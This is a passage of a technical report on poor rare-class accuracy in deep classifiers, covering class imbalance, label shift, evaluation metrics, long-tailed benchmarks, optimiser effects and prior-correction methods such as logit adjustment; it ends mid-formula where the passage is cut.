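# Poor accuracy on rare classes in deep classifiers: class imbalance, label shift and feature geometry

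## Class imbalance, label shift and how to score rare classes

A deep classifier is a neural network that assigns each input, such as a photograph or an X-ray, to one class from a fixed list. When its training data contain many examples of some classes and few of others, which is called class imbalance, the network usually does worst on the rare classes. Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, trained a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image network) on ImageNet-LT, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1,280 training images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. With the ordinary training loss, the network correctly classified about 66% of the test images from classes with more than 100 training images, and about 9% of those from classes with fewer than 20.

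More examples of the rare classes would help, but they are often impossible to get. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (2017), which introduced a large set of wildlife photographs from citizen scientists, treats imbalance as a property of the real world, because people see some species far more often than others. Some diseases are also far more common than others, and their frequencies change over time. An illness that is rare in August may be common in January, and this shift can change the error rate of an unchanged model.

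### The classifier and its notation

Write x for an input and y for its label, one of K classes. Every layer of the network except the last serves to turn x into a list of numbers, the feature vector h(x). The last layer holds one classifier vector w_c and one bias b_c for each class c, and computes a score for that class, the logit:

z_c = w_c · h(x) + b_c

The model predicts the class with the largest logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

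p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_d exp(z_d)

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss averages over training examples, not over classes, so the largest class in ImageNet-LT contributes 256 times as many terms as the smallest.

Let n_c be the number of training examples in class c and N the total. The class prior π_c = n_c / N is the share of training examples in class c. The class-conditional distribution p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs x within class y. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019) measures the severity of imbalance by the imbalance factor, which is the size of the largest training class divided by the size of the smallest.

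Bayes' rule ties these quantities together:

p(y|x) = π_y p(x|y) / Σ_c π_c p(x|c)

Cross-entropy training pushes the softmax output towards p(y|x), which depends on the class priors in the training data. The largest class in ImageNet-LT has 256 times as many training images as the smallest, so a model that had learned p(y|x) perfectly would choose the smallest class over the largest only if the photograph were more than 256 times as probable under the smallest class. That is the correct decision if classes occur at their training frequencies. Hong, Han and colleagues (2020) found in *Disentangling Label Distribution for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* that, on a test set with equally many images per class, the average probability a cross-entropy model gave to each class still followed the training frequencies.

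### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

When the data change after training, the effect depends on which part of the relation between x and y changes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives an example that can illustrate every case. In August, a clinic trains a pneumonia detector on the past year's chest X-rays, in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. The detector flags roughly 0.1% of patients for several months, then 5% in January.

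Under label shift, the class priors p(y) change while p(x|y) stays the same. During a pneumonia outbreak, for example, more patients have pneumonia, but the lungs of a pneumonia patient look the same as before. This changes p(y|x). If the outbreak comes in winter, a faint shadow that probably meant nothing in August is more likely to mean pneumonia in January, and a detector that uses the August prior will label too few of the doubtful cases as pneumonia.

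Suppose instead that the clinic has begun to X-ray a different mix of patients, whose films show more shadows, but the probability of pneumonia given any particular film is the same as before. This is covariate shift, in which p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. A detector that had learned p(y|x) well would need no correction.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x) caused by a change in what the label means. For example, the hospital might adopt stricter criteria for pneumonia, so that doctors now label some films healthy that they would have labelled pneumonia in August. If the mix of films has not changed, the detector still flags the same share of patients, so detecting the problem requires new labels. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, see no clear general solution short of recalibrating the labels or annotating part of the data again.

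The jump to 5% thus rules out a pure change of criteria, but it cannot decide between an outbreak and a new mix of films. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) raises the same difficulty for scanners: new equipment and a change in disease frequency can move a model's outputs in similar ways, yet the usual recalibration for new frequencies assumes that nothing else has changed. (The vocabulary varies here. That paper counts a new scanner as covariate shift, whereas Castro and colleagues give it a name of its own, acquisition shift, and say prevalence shift where this report says label shift.)

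Label shift is a plausible assumption where the class causes the input, as a disease causes a shadow on a film. Castro and colleagues propose testing this by asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. It would change a label that a radiologist reads off the film but not a laboratory result, so with laboratory labels the disease comes first and the image follows. By this test, the August detector is a less clean case of label shift than it looks, because its labels are diagnoses by physicians, who look at films as well as blood tests.

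Covariate shift and label shift can hold at the same time. When the input fully determines the label, p(y|x) is always zero or one and does not change with the class priors. Even then, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), label-shift methods are often the better choice, because they work with a list of class frequencies, which is much smaller than a distribution over images.

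### Accuracy, recall, precision and balanced accuracy

The following numbers are invented but consistent with the pneumonia example. In the autumn, the clinic sees 100,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia, and the detector finds 50 of them. By January, an outbreak has raised the true rate to 10%, but the detector has not changed.

| | Autumn: pneumonia | Autumn: healthy | January: pneumonia | January: healthy |
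|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 99,850 | 5,000 | 89,955 |

In the autumn the detector classifies 99,900 of 100,000 patients correctly, an accuracy of 99.9%. A rule that calls everyone healthy has the same accuracy, because 999 of every 1,000 patients are healthy, even though the detector finds half the cases and the rule finds none.

Recall is the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have pneumonia. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls for all classes, with each class counting equally. The rule that calls everyone healthy has a recall of 0% for pneumonia and 100% for healthy patients, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

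| Score | Autumn | January |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 95.0% |
| Recall on pneumonia | 50% | 50% |
| Recall on healthy | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Precision on pneumonia | 50% | 99% |

Accuracy fell and precision nearly doubled, although the detector classifies pneumonia patients exactly as before. Recall did not change because, as Lipton and colleagues prove, a fixed classifier's prediction depends on the true class only through x. If p(x|y) does not change, neither does the rate at which members of a class receive each prediction. This guarantee covers only label shift, so a new scanner can still change recall by changing p(x|y).

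Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that balanced accuracy (there called macro recall) equals the accuracy one would get after rescaling the confusion table so that all classes are equally common. With K classes, random guessing scores 1/K, whichever classes the guesser favours. Precision averaged over classes, by contrast, depends on how common each class is. So does F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which many papers average over classes and report as "macro F1" on the grounds that it treats classes equally. Two different formulas go by that name, and their values can differ by as much as 0.5.

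A change in class frequencies can shift a metric enough to matter in practice. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 30 medical image tasks and scored them first on balanced development data, then on samples in which the largest class was up to ten times the size of the smallest. Without recalibration, accuracy changed by up to 0.18 and F1 by up to 0.46, while balanced accuracy remained reliable.

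*Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) points out that per-class rates such as recall are stable because they ignore prevalence, so they give only part of the picture. A patient who has just been flagged wants to know how likely the flag is to be correct. This is the precision, which in the table is about 50% in autumn and nearly 100% in January. Per-class recall and balanced accuracy are the right scores for comparing training methods on rare classes, but deciding whether to act on a prediction requires the precision at the class frequencies where the model will run.

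### A balanced test set is itself a label shift

Most studies of imbalanced training train a model on long-tailed data and test it on a set with the same number of images per class, the protocol laid out in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019). Plain accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal on such a test set, but its class priors differ from those in training. The largest ImageNet-LT class makes up 1.1% of the training images and the smallest 0.004%, while each makes up 0.1% of the test set. The images within a class come from the same source in both sets, so this is label shift almost by construction, and Hong and colleagues treat it as such.

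The class frequencies in the test set have a large effect on overall accuracy. The ResNet-50 from the opening example scores 44.9% on the balanced test set. The same network would score roughly 59% if its recall in each group of classes were weighted by that group's share of the training images. The score rises because rare classes then receive very little weight. *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020) reports that classes with fewer than 20 images each contain 1,643 of the 115,846 training images, or 1.4%.

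A low score on rare classes in a balanced test can have two causes, which call for different remedies. The network may have learned those classes poorly, or it may have learned them reasonably well but assigned them lower probabilities because they were rare in training. A correction for the class priors, derived in a later section, can recover the accuracy lost to the second cause.

Hong and colleagues also object to the protocol because the data a model is used on may well be long-tailed too, and a model tuned for equal class frequencies would then be tuned for the wrong ones. The objection seems right for anyone deploying a model. It is weaker as a complaint about measurement, because recall for each class can be computed on any test set with enough examples of that class. Castro and colleagues warn that rebalancing the classes during training also creates a label shift, between the rebalanced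 training data and the population.

### The usual benchmarks

Papers on this topic often use the same four image datasets. The figures below come from Zhu and colleagues, and the CIFAR-100-LT row describes the most imbalanced version they tested.

| Benchmark | Classes | Training images | Largest and smallest class | Imbalance factor | Head / medium / tail classes | Test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
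| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 10,847 | 500 and 5 | 100 | 35 / 35 / 30 | 100 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,846 | 1,280 and 5 | 256 | 385 / 479 / 136 | 50 |
| Places-LT | 365 | 62,500 | 4,980 and 5 | 996 | 131 / 163 / 71 | 100 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,513 | 1,000 and 2 | 500 | 842 / 4,076 / 3,224 | 3 |

Only iNaturalist 2018, a collection of species photographs, is naturally long-tailed. For the others, researchers removed training images from a larger dataset. Cui and colleagues did this to CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, so that class sizes fall exponentially from one class to the next, and left the test set unchanged. They built versions with imbalance factors from 10 to 200. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019) introduced ImageNet-LT (objects) and Places-LT (scenes), drawing class sizes from a Pareto distribution, a standard model of long tails.

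That paper also set the usual class groups. Head classes have more than 100 training images, medium classes 20 to 100, and tail classes fewer than 20; many papers call these groups many-shot, medium-shot and few-shot. Places-LT and iNaturalist 2018 use the same cut-offs. For CIFAR-100-LT, Zhu and colleagues group classes by size rank: the 35 largest are head, the next 35 medium and the last 30 tail. The two rules agree at an imbalance factor of 100, but at a factor of 10 the smallest class still has 50 images, so every "tail" class would count as medium under the ImageNet-LT cut-offs. Tail results from the milder CIFAR versions are therefore weak evidence about classes with a handful of examples.

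The published counts do not always match. *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* puts 391 ImageNet-LT classes in the head group, while Zhu and colleagues put 385, presumably because a few classes have exactly 100 images. For Places-LT, the original paper gives 184,500 training images, and later papers give 62,500. The ImageNet-LT difference is too small to affect a comparison between methods. The Places-LT difference would matter a good deal if two research teams had trained on different sets, so it is worth checking which files a result used.

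Small test sets also make per-class scores imprecise. iNaturalist has three test images per species, so the measured recall for a single class can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, and only averages over many classes are very informative. The imbalance factor does not measure how difficult a dataset is. With ordinary softmax, Zhu and colleagues found a tail recall of 60% on iNaturalist 2018 but 9% on ImageNet-LT, even though ImageNet-LT's imbalance factor is about half as large.

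## Finding out why a rare class is predicted badly

A low score on a rare class may come from the class priors, as explained above, or from poor learning, which has several possible causes. The network may have been trained on too few examples of the class to learn what it looks like. Training may have stopped while accuracy on the rare classes was still improving. Or the features may separate the classes well while the last layer misplaces the boundaries between them.

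Some fixes take far more work than others. Collecting new photographs of a rare species may take years, whereas correcting for class frequencies takes one line of code and no training. It is therefore worth running a few quick tests before choosing a method.

### Training recall and test recall

The simplest test is to compute recall for each group of classes on both the training and test images. If the network misses rare-class images that it trained on, it has not fitted them. If it recognises most of the rare-class training images but few new ones, it has memorised its examples without learning what they have in common.

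Zhu and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet-LT with the ordinary loss for 200 passes through the data. Its tail recall was about 9% on the test set, nearly half its value on the training set, so training recall must have been below 20%. Scarcity alone is unlikely to explain this, because a large network can usually memorise a handful of images.

The same team's results on Places-LT were quite different. With a training loss that corrects for class frequencies, the network recognised 83% of tail-class images in training but only 20% in testing, compared with 84% and 35% for head classes. The gap between head and tail classes therefore appeared almost entirely on new images.

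Zhu and colleagues express this as a relative generalisation gap, the percentage of training recall that disappears in testing:

gap = 100 × (training recall − test recall) / training recall

In the Places-LT example, the gap is 75% for tail classes and 58% for head classes. The paper then adds the gap to the training error to get one score per group, and compares methods by the spread between the best and worst groups. For diagnosis, it is better to keep the gap and the training error separate, because a group the network never fitted can get the same score as one it memorised.

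### Too few examples

How much does scarcity limit accuracy, if everything else is done well? Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, proved a lower bound for two classes, one common and one rare. They measure excess risk, which is a classifier's error rate on a balanced test set minus the error rate of the best possible classifier. For any learning method, there is some pair of class distributions on which the expected excess risk is at least

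1 / (600 × n_min^(1/3))

where n_min is the number of training examples in the rare class. The size of the common class does not appear. Eight times as many rare examples halve the bound, since the cube root of 8 is 2. Going from 5 images to 40 would do it, and halving the bound again would take 320.

On a balanced test set, the best classifier picks whichever class makes the input x more probable, so it must compare p(x|common) with p(x|rare). Unlimited examples of the common class would determine p(x|common) exactly but would not reduce the uncertainty about p(x|rare).

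Chatterji and colleagues also show that a simple method achieves this rate, up to a constant factor. It discards common examples at random until the classes are equal in size, divides the range of inputs into K bins, and predicts the more frequent label in each bin. The power of one third comes from choosing K to balance two errors. Narrower bins follow the true densities more closely, with an error of about 1/K. But each bin then holds only about n_min/K examples of each class, so its counts have a relative error of about √(K/n_min). The two errors are equal when K is about n_min^(1/3), which makes both about 1/n_min^(1/3).

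The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the class densities are Lipschitz, meaning here that the density at two points differs by no more than the distance between them. The theorem assumes no other relation between the two classes. The bound also describes the worst case, and its constant is so small that with 5 rare examples it guarantees an excess error of only 0.1 percentage points. It is therefore no use for predicting the accuracy of an image classifier. The claim that extra common examples cannot replace rare ones may still carry over.

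Chatterji and colleagues tested this on photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They started with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, kept a fifth of these for validation, and trained convolutional networks with losses that give the rare class more weight. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 percentage points. Adding only cats raised accuracy little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original 5:1 ratio was less than 2 points better than adding the dogs alone.

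Real images break one assumption, because a network can learn edges, textures and shapes from common classes and use them for rare ones. Surplus images of common classes can therefore be useful. In a comparison that Chatterji and colleagues compiled from earlier papers, discarding them lowered accuracy by about 6 points on a version of CIFAR-100 with an imbalance factor of 10 (53.1%, against 59.5% for the best method).

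Someone who cannot get more examples of a rare class can train on half of the existing ones and measure how far recall on that class falls. A steep fall suggests that more data would help. If recall hardly changes, the poor accuracy probably has another cause.

### Why the first updates favour large classes

The low training recall on ImageNet-LT calls for a different explanation, and one candidate is the training signal itself. Gradient descent changes each classifier vector w_c in proportion to an update signal, summed over the training examples:

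Δ_c = Σ_(x in class c) (1 − p_c(x)) h(x) − Σ_(x in other classes) p_c(x) h(x)

Examples of class c pull the weight vector w_c towards their own feature vectors, and all other examples push it away from theirs. Zhu and colleagues call the sum of the pulls the reward and the sum of the pushes the penalty. When class c is rare, few examples contribute to the reward, while nearly the whole training set contributes to the penalty.

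To see the size of this effect, they consider a simplified start. The network gives every class the probability 1/K, and every entry of every feature vector equals the same positive number v. The reward is then v × n_c × (1 − 1/K) and the penalty is v × (N − n_c)/K, so that

Δ_c = (v/K) × (K × n_c − N)

The first update is therefore proportional to the number of classes times the class size, minus the total number of examples. CIFAR-100-LT, at an imbalance factor of 100, has 100 classes and 10,847 images:

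| Class size | K × n_c − N | Direction of the first update |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50,000 − 10,847 = +39,153 | Up |
| 108 | 10,800 − 10,847 = −47 | Almost none |
| 5 | 500 − 10,847 = −10,347 | Down |

The signal changes sign at the average class size, N/K, which is about 108 images. Because class sizes fall exponentially, only about a third of the classes are larger than that. The first step lowers the logits of the other classes, even on their own images.

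Part of this effect is the network learning the class priors. If all feature vectors are identical, the network cannot tell images apart, so it can learn only class frequency. For a general p_c, the signal in this setting is v × (n_c − N × p_c), which reaches zero when p_c equals the class prior n_c/N. The derivation therefore does not show that features for rare classes must end up worse, and Zhu and colleagues say it does not describe the whole course of training.

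A more general version lets the inputs differ. It comes from Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*. For a linear classifier that starts with all weights at zero, the first update to w_c is proportional to

π_c × (mean input of class c) − (1/K) × (mean input of all classes)

Only the first term contains anything specific to class c, and the class prior multiplies it. In CIFAR-100-LT, that prior is 0.046 for the largest class and 0.00046 for the smallest, so even the useful part of the signal, about what the class looks like, is 100 times weaker for the smallest class.

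Zhu and colleagues also measured rewards and penalties in real networks by adding them up over one pass through the data without changing the weights. The ratio of net signal to reward was similar for all groups of classes on balanced datasets. With the ordinary loss on imbalanced datasets, it was larger for head classes than for tail classes, which is consistent with the derivation.

### Slow learning of rare classes

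A weak signal would matter less if one could simply take larger steps. Kunstner and colleagues use a toy problem to show why this fails. Suppose each class has its own parameter w_c, whose loss is w_c²/2, and training minimises the average of these losses weighted by class prior. With step size α, gradient descent gives

w_c after t steps = (1 − α × π_c)^t × (starting value)

The largest class limits the step size, because a step size much above 1/π_c for that class makes its parameter overshoot. At a step size of 1/π_c, the largest class reaches its optimum in one step. A class with a hundredth as many examples closes 1% of its remaining distance per step, so it needs 69 steps to get halfway.

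Adam, a widely used optimiser, largely avoids this because it divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. If a class prior makes all of those gradients 100 times smaller, the division cancels that factor. Theorists often study sign descent instead, a simpler method that uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount.

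Language models provide a large-scale test. At each position in a text, they predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, so they are classifiers with one class for each token in the vocabulary. Token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k. Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each covered about 10% of the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while the Adam optimizer made progress on every group.

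Several further experiments suggest that class frequency is a cause here and does not merely accompany some other feature of language:

- They added about 10,000 new classes with 5 images each to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images per class, by copying digits and drawing a barcode in one corner. The new classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent fitted the original digits but made almost no progress on the new half, while Adam made progress on both.
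- A ResNet-18 learned about equally fast with SGD and Adam on a balanced subset of ImageNet. When the class sizes followed Zipf's law instead, SGD fell behind on the rarer classes.
- The gap also appeared in a linear model with random inputs, and when every step used the entire dataset. Rare classes therefore do not fall behind merely because small batches often leave them out.

*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) repeated the barcode experiment. Gradient descent again made negligible progress on the small classes, while Adam and two newer optimisers, Shampoo and Muon, fitted both halves.

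Kunstner and colleagues also prove how fast the loss falls in a simplified problem where all examples of a class are identical and different classes have nothing in common. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss of class c after time t is proportional to 1/(π_c × t), where π_c is the frequency of the class. A class that is 100 times rarer therefore takes about 100 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a speed that does not depend on class frequency. In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) extend the theory to a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. When word frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of steps that gradient descent needs for an accurate model grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size. For sign descent it grows with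 the square root of the vocabulary size, which they estimate makes sign descent 100 times faster at common vocabulary sizes. This advantage depends on the heavy tail, and sign descent scales worse than gradient descent when frequencies fall off faster than under Zipf's law.

### Is class imbalance the whole explanation?

Later work supports the link between class frequency and learning speed, but not the idea that this link fully explains Adam's advantage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a small language model on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. With every optimiser, the model soon answered questions about the most frequent people almost perfectly. Its accuracy on the rare ones was poor with SGD, better with Adam and best with Muon. Muon equalises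 the strength of the directions within each weight matrix's update, so that frequent facts do not dominate the update.

Whether SGD falls behind Adam also depends on batch size. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter language model on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning SGD and Adam carefully at each batch size. SGD matched Adam at the smallest batch size, 64, and fell behind as batches grew. In another run, with a billion-parameter model and a batch size of 16, SGD did better than Adam. Text is just as imbalanced whatever the batch size, so imbalance alone cannot make SGD fall behind.

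These results fit the theory better than they might seem to. For a fixed amount of text, batches of 64 allow 16 times as many steps as batches of 1,024. Srećković and colleagues found that SGD could catch up at larger batch sizes if it ran for more steps, which is roughly what we would expect if gradient descent does learn rare tokens, but slowly.

The results of the newest study, *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026), are harder to explain by class imbalance alone. The study compared final training losses on text, images, DNA and molecules. Adam kept an advantage on human DNA, even though the vocabulary had only five symbols with nearly equal frequencies. SGD could do better than Adam when training a vision transformer on ImageNet-21K, whose 19,167 classes have a heavy-tailed distribution. Across all these tasks, the advantage moved from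 SGD to Adam as batches grew, but for images this happened at much larger batch sizes. The study compares average losses, so it does not show which optimiser fits the rare classes better.

Slow learning is possible in image classifiers, but it should be checked before switching to Adam. Zhu and colleagues used SGD, with batches of 128 or 256, because earlier work had found that it generalises better than Adam on images. Kunstner and colleagues caution that their results concern training loss, and that fitting a class with few examples more closely may just mean overfitting it.

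Plotting the training loss separately for rare classes shows whether it is still falling when training ends. The average loss can hide this when rare classes make up little of the data. In ImageNet-LT, the classes with fewer than 20 images hold only 1.4% of the training set, so the average may look flat long before the model has learned them. In language, rare tokens together make up much of the data, so slow progress on them does show in the average.

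### Are the features or the last layer at fault?

A network with good features can still have a bad last layer. You can test for this by freezing every other layer and retraining the last one on batches in which all classes are equally common. The features stay the same, so any gain must come from the last layer.

The test comes from Kang and colleagues' *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, which also laid out the balanced-test protocol. According to *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), Kang and colleagues found that features learned from ordinary, imbalanced batches can support good recognition of rare classes once the last layer has been retrained in this way. They called the procedure classifier retraining (cRT), and its published scores on ImageNet-LT are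 49.6% overall and 27.3% on tail classes. They also noticed that head classes tend to have longer classifier vectors, which raises their logits, and proposed shortening the vectors without any retraining. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, this rescaling raised tail recall on ImageNet-LT from 9% to 31%.

A gain from retraining does not by itself show that the classifier vectors pointed in the wrong directions. Balanced batches also remove the influence of the class priors, and one can do that much more cheaply by adjusting the logits of the finished network, as the next section explains. The informative comparison is therefore between the two. Zhu and colleagues report both, in test recall (%):

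| | Ordinary loss: head / tail | After prior correction: head / tail | After last-layer retraining: head / tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 66.0 / 8.8 | 61.4 / 28.2 | 61.9 / 27.0 |
| Places-LT | 38.5 / 3.5 | 36.1 / 17.9 | 37.3 / 14.4 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 75.3 / 60.0 | 69.3 / 69.8 | 72.9 / 66.2 |

On all three datasets, correcting for the priors raised tail recall at least as much as retraining did, so retraining may work here mainly by correcting for the priors too. On iNaturalist the correction closed the gap between head and tail, so the class priors seem to explain nearly all of the original difference. On ImageNet-LT it more than tripled tail recall but left a gap of 33 points, which retraining did not reduce much further. The remaining gap probably comes from the features or from the small number of examples.

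A failed retraining test is less conclusive than a successful one. The new last layer learns from the same few images as the old one and may overfit them. The rest of the network was also trained on those images, so their features may not match those of new images, as a later section explains. If enough rare examples are available, retraining the last layer on images the network has never seen gives a better estimate of the accuracy the features allow.

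### Retraining after the priors have been corrected

Terven and colleagues tested whether retraining the last layer still helps when a network has already been trained with a correction for class priors. They first trained a whole network with Balanced Softmax, a loss that adds the log class prior to each logit during training. They then froze its features and retrained only the last layer, starting from its existing weights, so the networks before and after retraining share the same features. Each retraining batch had 8 images from each of 16 randomly chosen classes (or from all 10 classes in CIFAR-10-LT). They ran the experiment with three random seeds and always used the final network, so they could not select a checkpoint by its test score.

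The table gives the average test recall (%) before and after retraining. The CIFAR-100-LT version has an imbalance factor of 100.

| | Head | Medium | Tail | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | 61.9 → 57.2 | 40.4 → 41.0 | 19.9 → 25.1 | 40.7 → 41.1 |
| ImageNet-LT | 63.6 → 54.5 | 51.4 → 48.5 | 38.2 → 45.1 | 51.0 → 49.4 |
| Places-LT | 36.8 → 26.2 | 27.5 → 30.5 | 18.6 → 28.4 | 27.6 → 28.4 |

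Tail recall rose by about 5, 7 and 10 points, and it rose with every seed on every dataset tested. Head recall fell by about 5, 9 and 11 points. Overall accuracy changed little, and on ImageNet-LT it went down. Retraining took only 7–9% of the original training time on the two larger datasets, but in these results it mostly moved accuracy from common classes to rare ones.

The tail gains may also be weak evidence of a faulty last layer, because the second stage appears to correct for class frequency twice. Balanced batches already remove the class priors from the data, yet the loss keeps the log-prior term, which the finished network omits when it makes predictions. Correcting twice would favour rare classes too strongly on a balanced test. The Places-LT results look like such an overcorrection, since head classes have the lowest recall of the three groups. Terven and colleagues acknowledge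 that they did not try other losses in the second stage. Repeating it with ordinary cross-entropy, which would correct only once, would show how much of the gain remains.

Their results for the original cRT procedure avoid this problem because cRT uses ordinary cross-entropy in both stages. Compared with a network trained only with cross-entropy, cRT raised tail recall from 9.9% to 14.8% on CIFAR-100-LT, from 22.4% to 32.5% on ImageNet-LT and from 6.6% to 13.7% on Places-LT. Head recall fell by less than 4 points on each dataset. However, these gains include the effect of removing the priors, and Balanced Softmax alone reached higher tail recall than cRT on all three datasets.

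The tail scores in this study are probably not comparable with those of Zhu and colleagues. This study's overall scores are almost exactly the unweighted average of its three group scores, which is what equal-sized groups would produce. The usual ImageNet-LT groups have 385, 479 and 136 classes. With those sizes, the group scores before retraining would give an overall accuracy of 54.3%, but the paper reports 51.0%. Its tail group therefore seems to include many classes with more than 20 images, which would help explain why ordinary cross-entropy scores 22% on the tail here and only 9% in the other study.

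The design is still useful as a control for more complicated methods. Terven and colleagues also tried adding artificial training points near the class boundaries while retraining the last layer on CIFAR-100-LT. Tail recall rose from 19.9% in the original network to 20.7%, but retraining without those points gave 25.1%, so adding them lowered recall. Without the control, the researchers might have credited the artificial points with an improvement.

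### Reading the results together

The tests are best run in the order of the table, which roughly goes from least to most effort. More than one cause can be present, as on ImageNet-LT, so each step should be judged by how much of the gap between head and tail remains after it. Head recall should be recorded every time, because a method can raise tail recall just by predicting rare classes more often.

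| Test | Pattern for rare classes | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test recall | Low on both | The network has not fitted them. The class priors or slow learning are likely causes; check whether their training loss is still falling. |
| Training and test recall | High in training, low in testing | The network has memorised too few examples. More varied data, regularisation or a pretrained model may help. |
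| Test recall after a prior correction | Rises to about the level of the head classes | The class priors were the main cause, and the features are probably good enough. |
| Test recall after last-layer retraining | Rises well above the prior-corrected score, at little cost to head classes | The features separate the classes, but the classifier vectors were poor. In the extreme case, minority collapse, those of the rare classes coincide. |
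| Test recall after both | Stays low | The features do not separate the rare classes on new images, or there are too few examples to place the boundaries. |

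## Correcting predictions when the class frequencies are known

If the class frequencies change after training and the new ones are known, a short formula corrects the model's probabilities without retraining. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) already called the formula well known in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. One of their examples is the case-control study, in which researchers recruit as many people with a disease as without it. A model trained on such data gives probabilities suited to a population in which half the people are ill.

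### Replacing the old priors with new ones

Let π_c be the prior of class c in training and π'_c its prior in use. Assume label shift, so that p(x|c) is the same in both. Bayes' rule for the training data then means that p(x|c) = p(c|x) p(x) / π_c. Substituting this into Bayes' rule for the new data gives

p'(c|x) = (π'_c / π_c) × p(c|x) × p(x) / p'(x)

The factor p(x)/p'(x) is the same for every class, so there is no need to know it. It is whatever makes the new probabilities sum to one:

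p'(c|x) = (π'_c / π_c) p(c|x) / Σ_d (π'_d / π_d) p(d|x)

So the correction multiplies each probability by the ratio of the new prior to the old one, then divides by the total. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so multiplying a probability by this ratio is the same as adding its logarithm to the logit:

z'_c = z_c + log(π'_c / π_c)

If all the new priors are equal, as in a balanced test set, log π'_c is the same for every class and has no effect. The corrected score is then z_c − log π_c.

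### A worked example

Suppose a rare class makes up 1% of the training data and a common class 99%. For some input, the model gives the rare class a probability of 0.20.

| | Rare class | Common class |
|---|---|---|
| Training prior | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Model's probability | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| **Equal priors:** new prior / old prior | 50 | 0.505 |
| Product | 10 | 0.404 |
| Corrected probability | 0.96 | 0.04 |
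| **10% rare:** new prior / old prior | 10 | 0.909 |
| Product | 2 | 0.727 |
| Corrected probability | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The right label for the same input and model is the common class at the training frequencies, but changes to the rare class if the priors are equal or the rare class has a frequency of 10%.

With two classes, the correction is equivalent to moving the decision threshold. If the rare class made up 1% of the training data, the predicted probability needed to choose it drops from 0.5 to 0.01 when the new priors are equal, or to about 0.083 when the rare class makes up 10% of the new data.

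The formula also works when the training set is balanced and the test data are not. Saerens and colleagues trained small networks on 50 patients from each of two classes, then tested them on data in which one class made up 20%. Correcting the predictions with the true class frequencies raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% on a diabetes dataset and from 68.0% to 79.1% on a liver disorders dataset. On a breast cancer dataset, accuracy rose only from 91.3% to 92.6%, perhaps because fewer predictions were uncertain enough for a change of priors to reverse them.

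### After training or inside the loss

*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to correct a classifier for equal class priors. Both use a coefficient τ, which equals 1 in the formula above.

The first way leaves training alone and corrects the finished model, which then predicts the class with the largest value of

z_c − τ log π_c

The second way puts the priors into the training loss:

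−log [ exp(z_y + τ log π_y) / Σ_c exp(z_c + τ log π_c) ]

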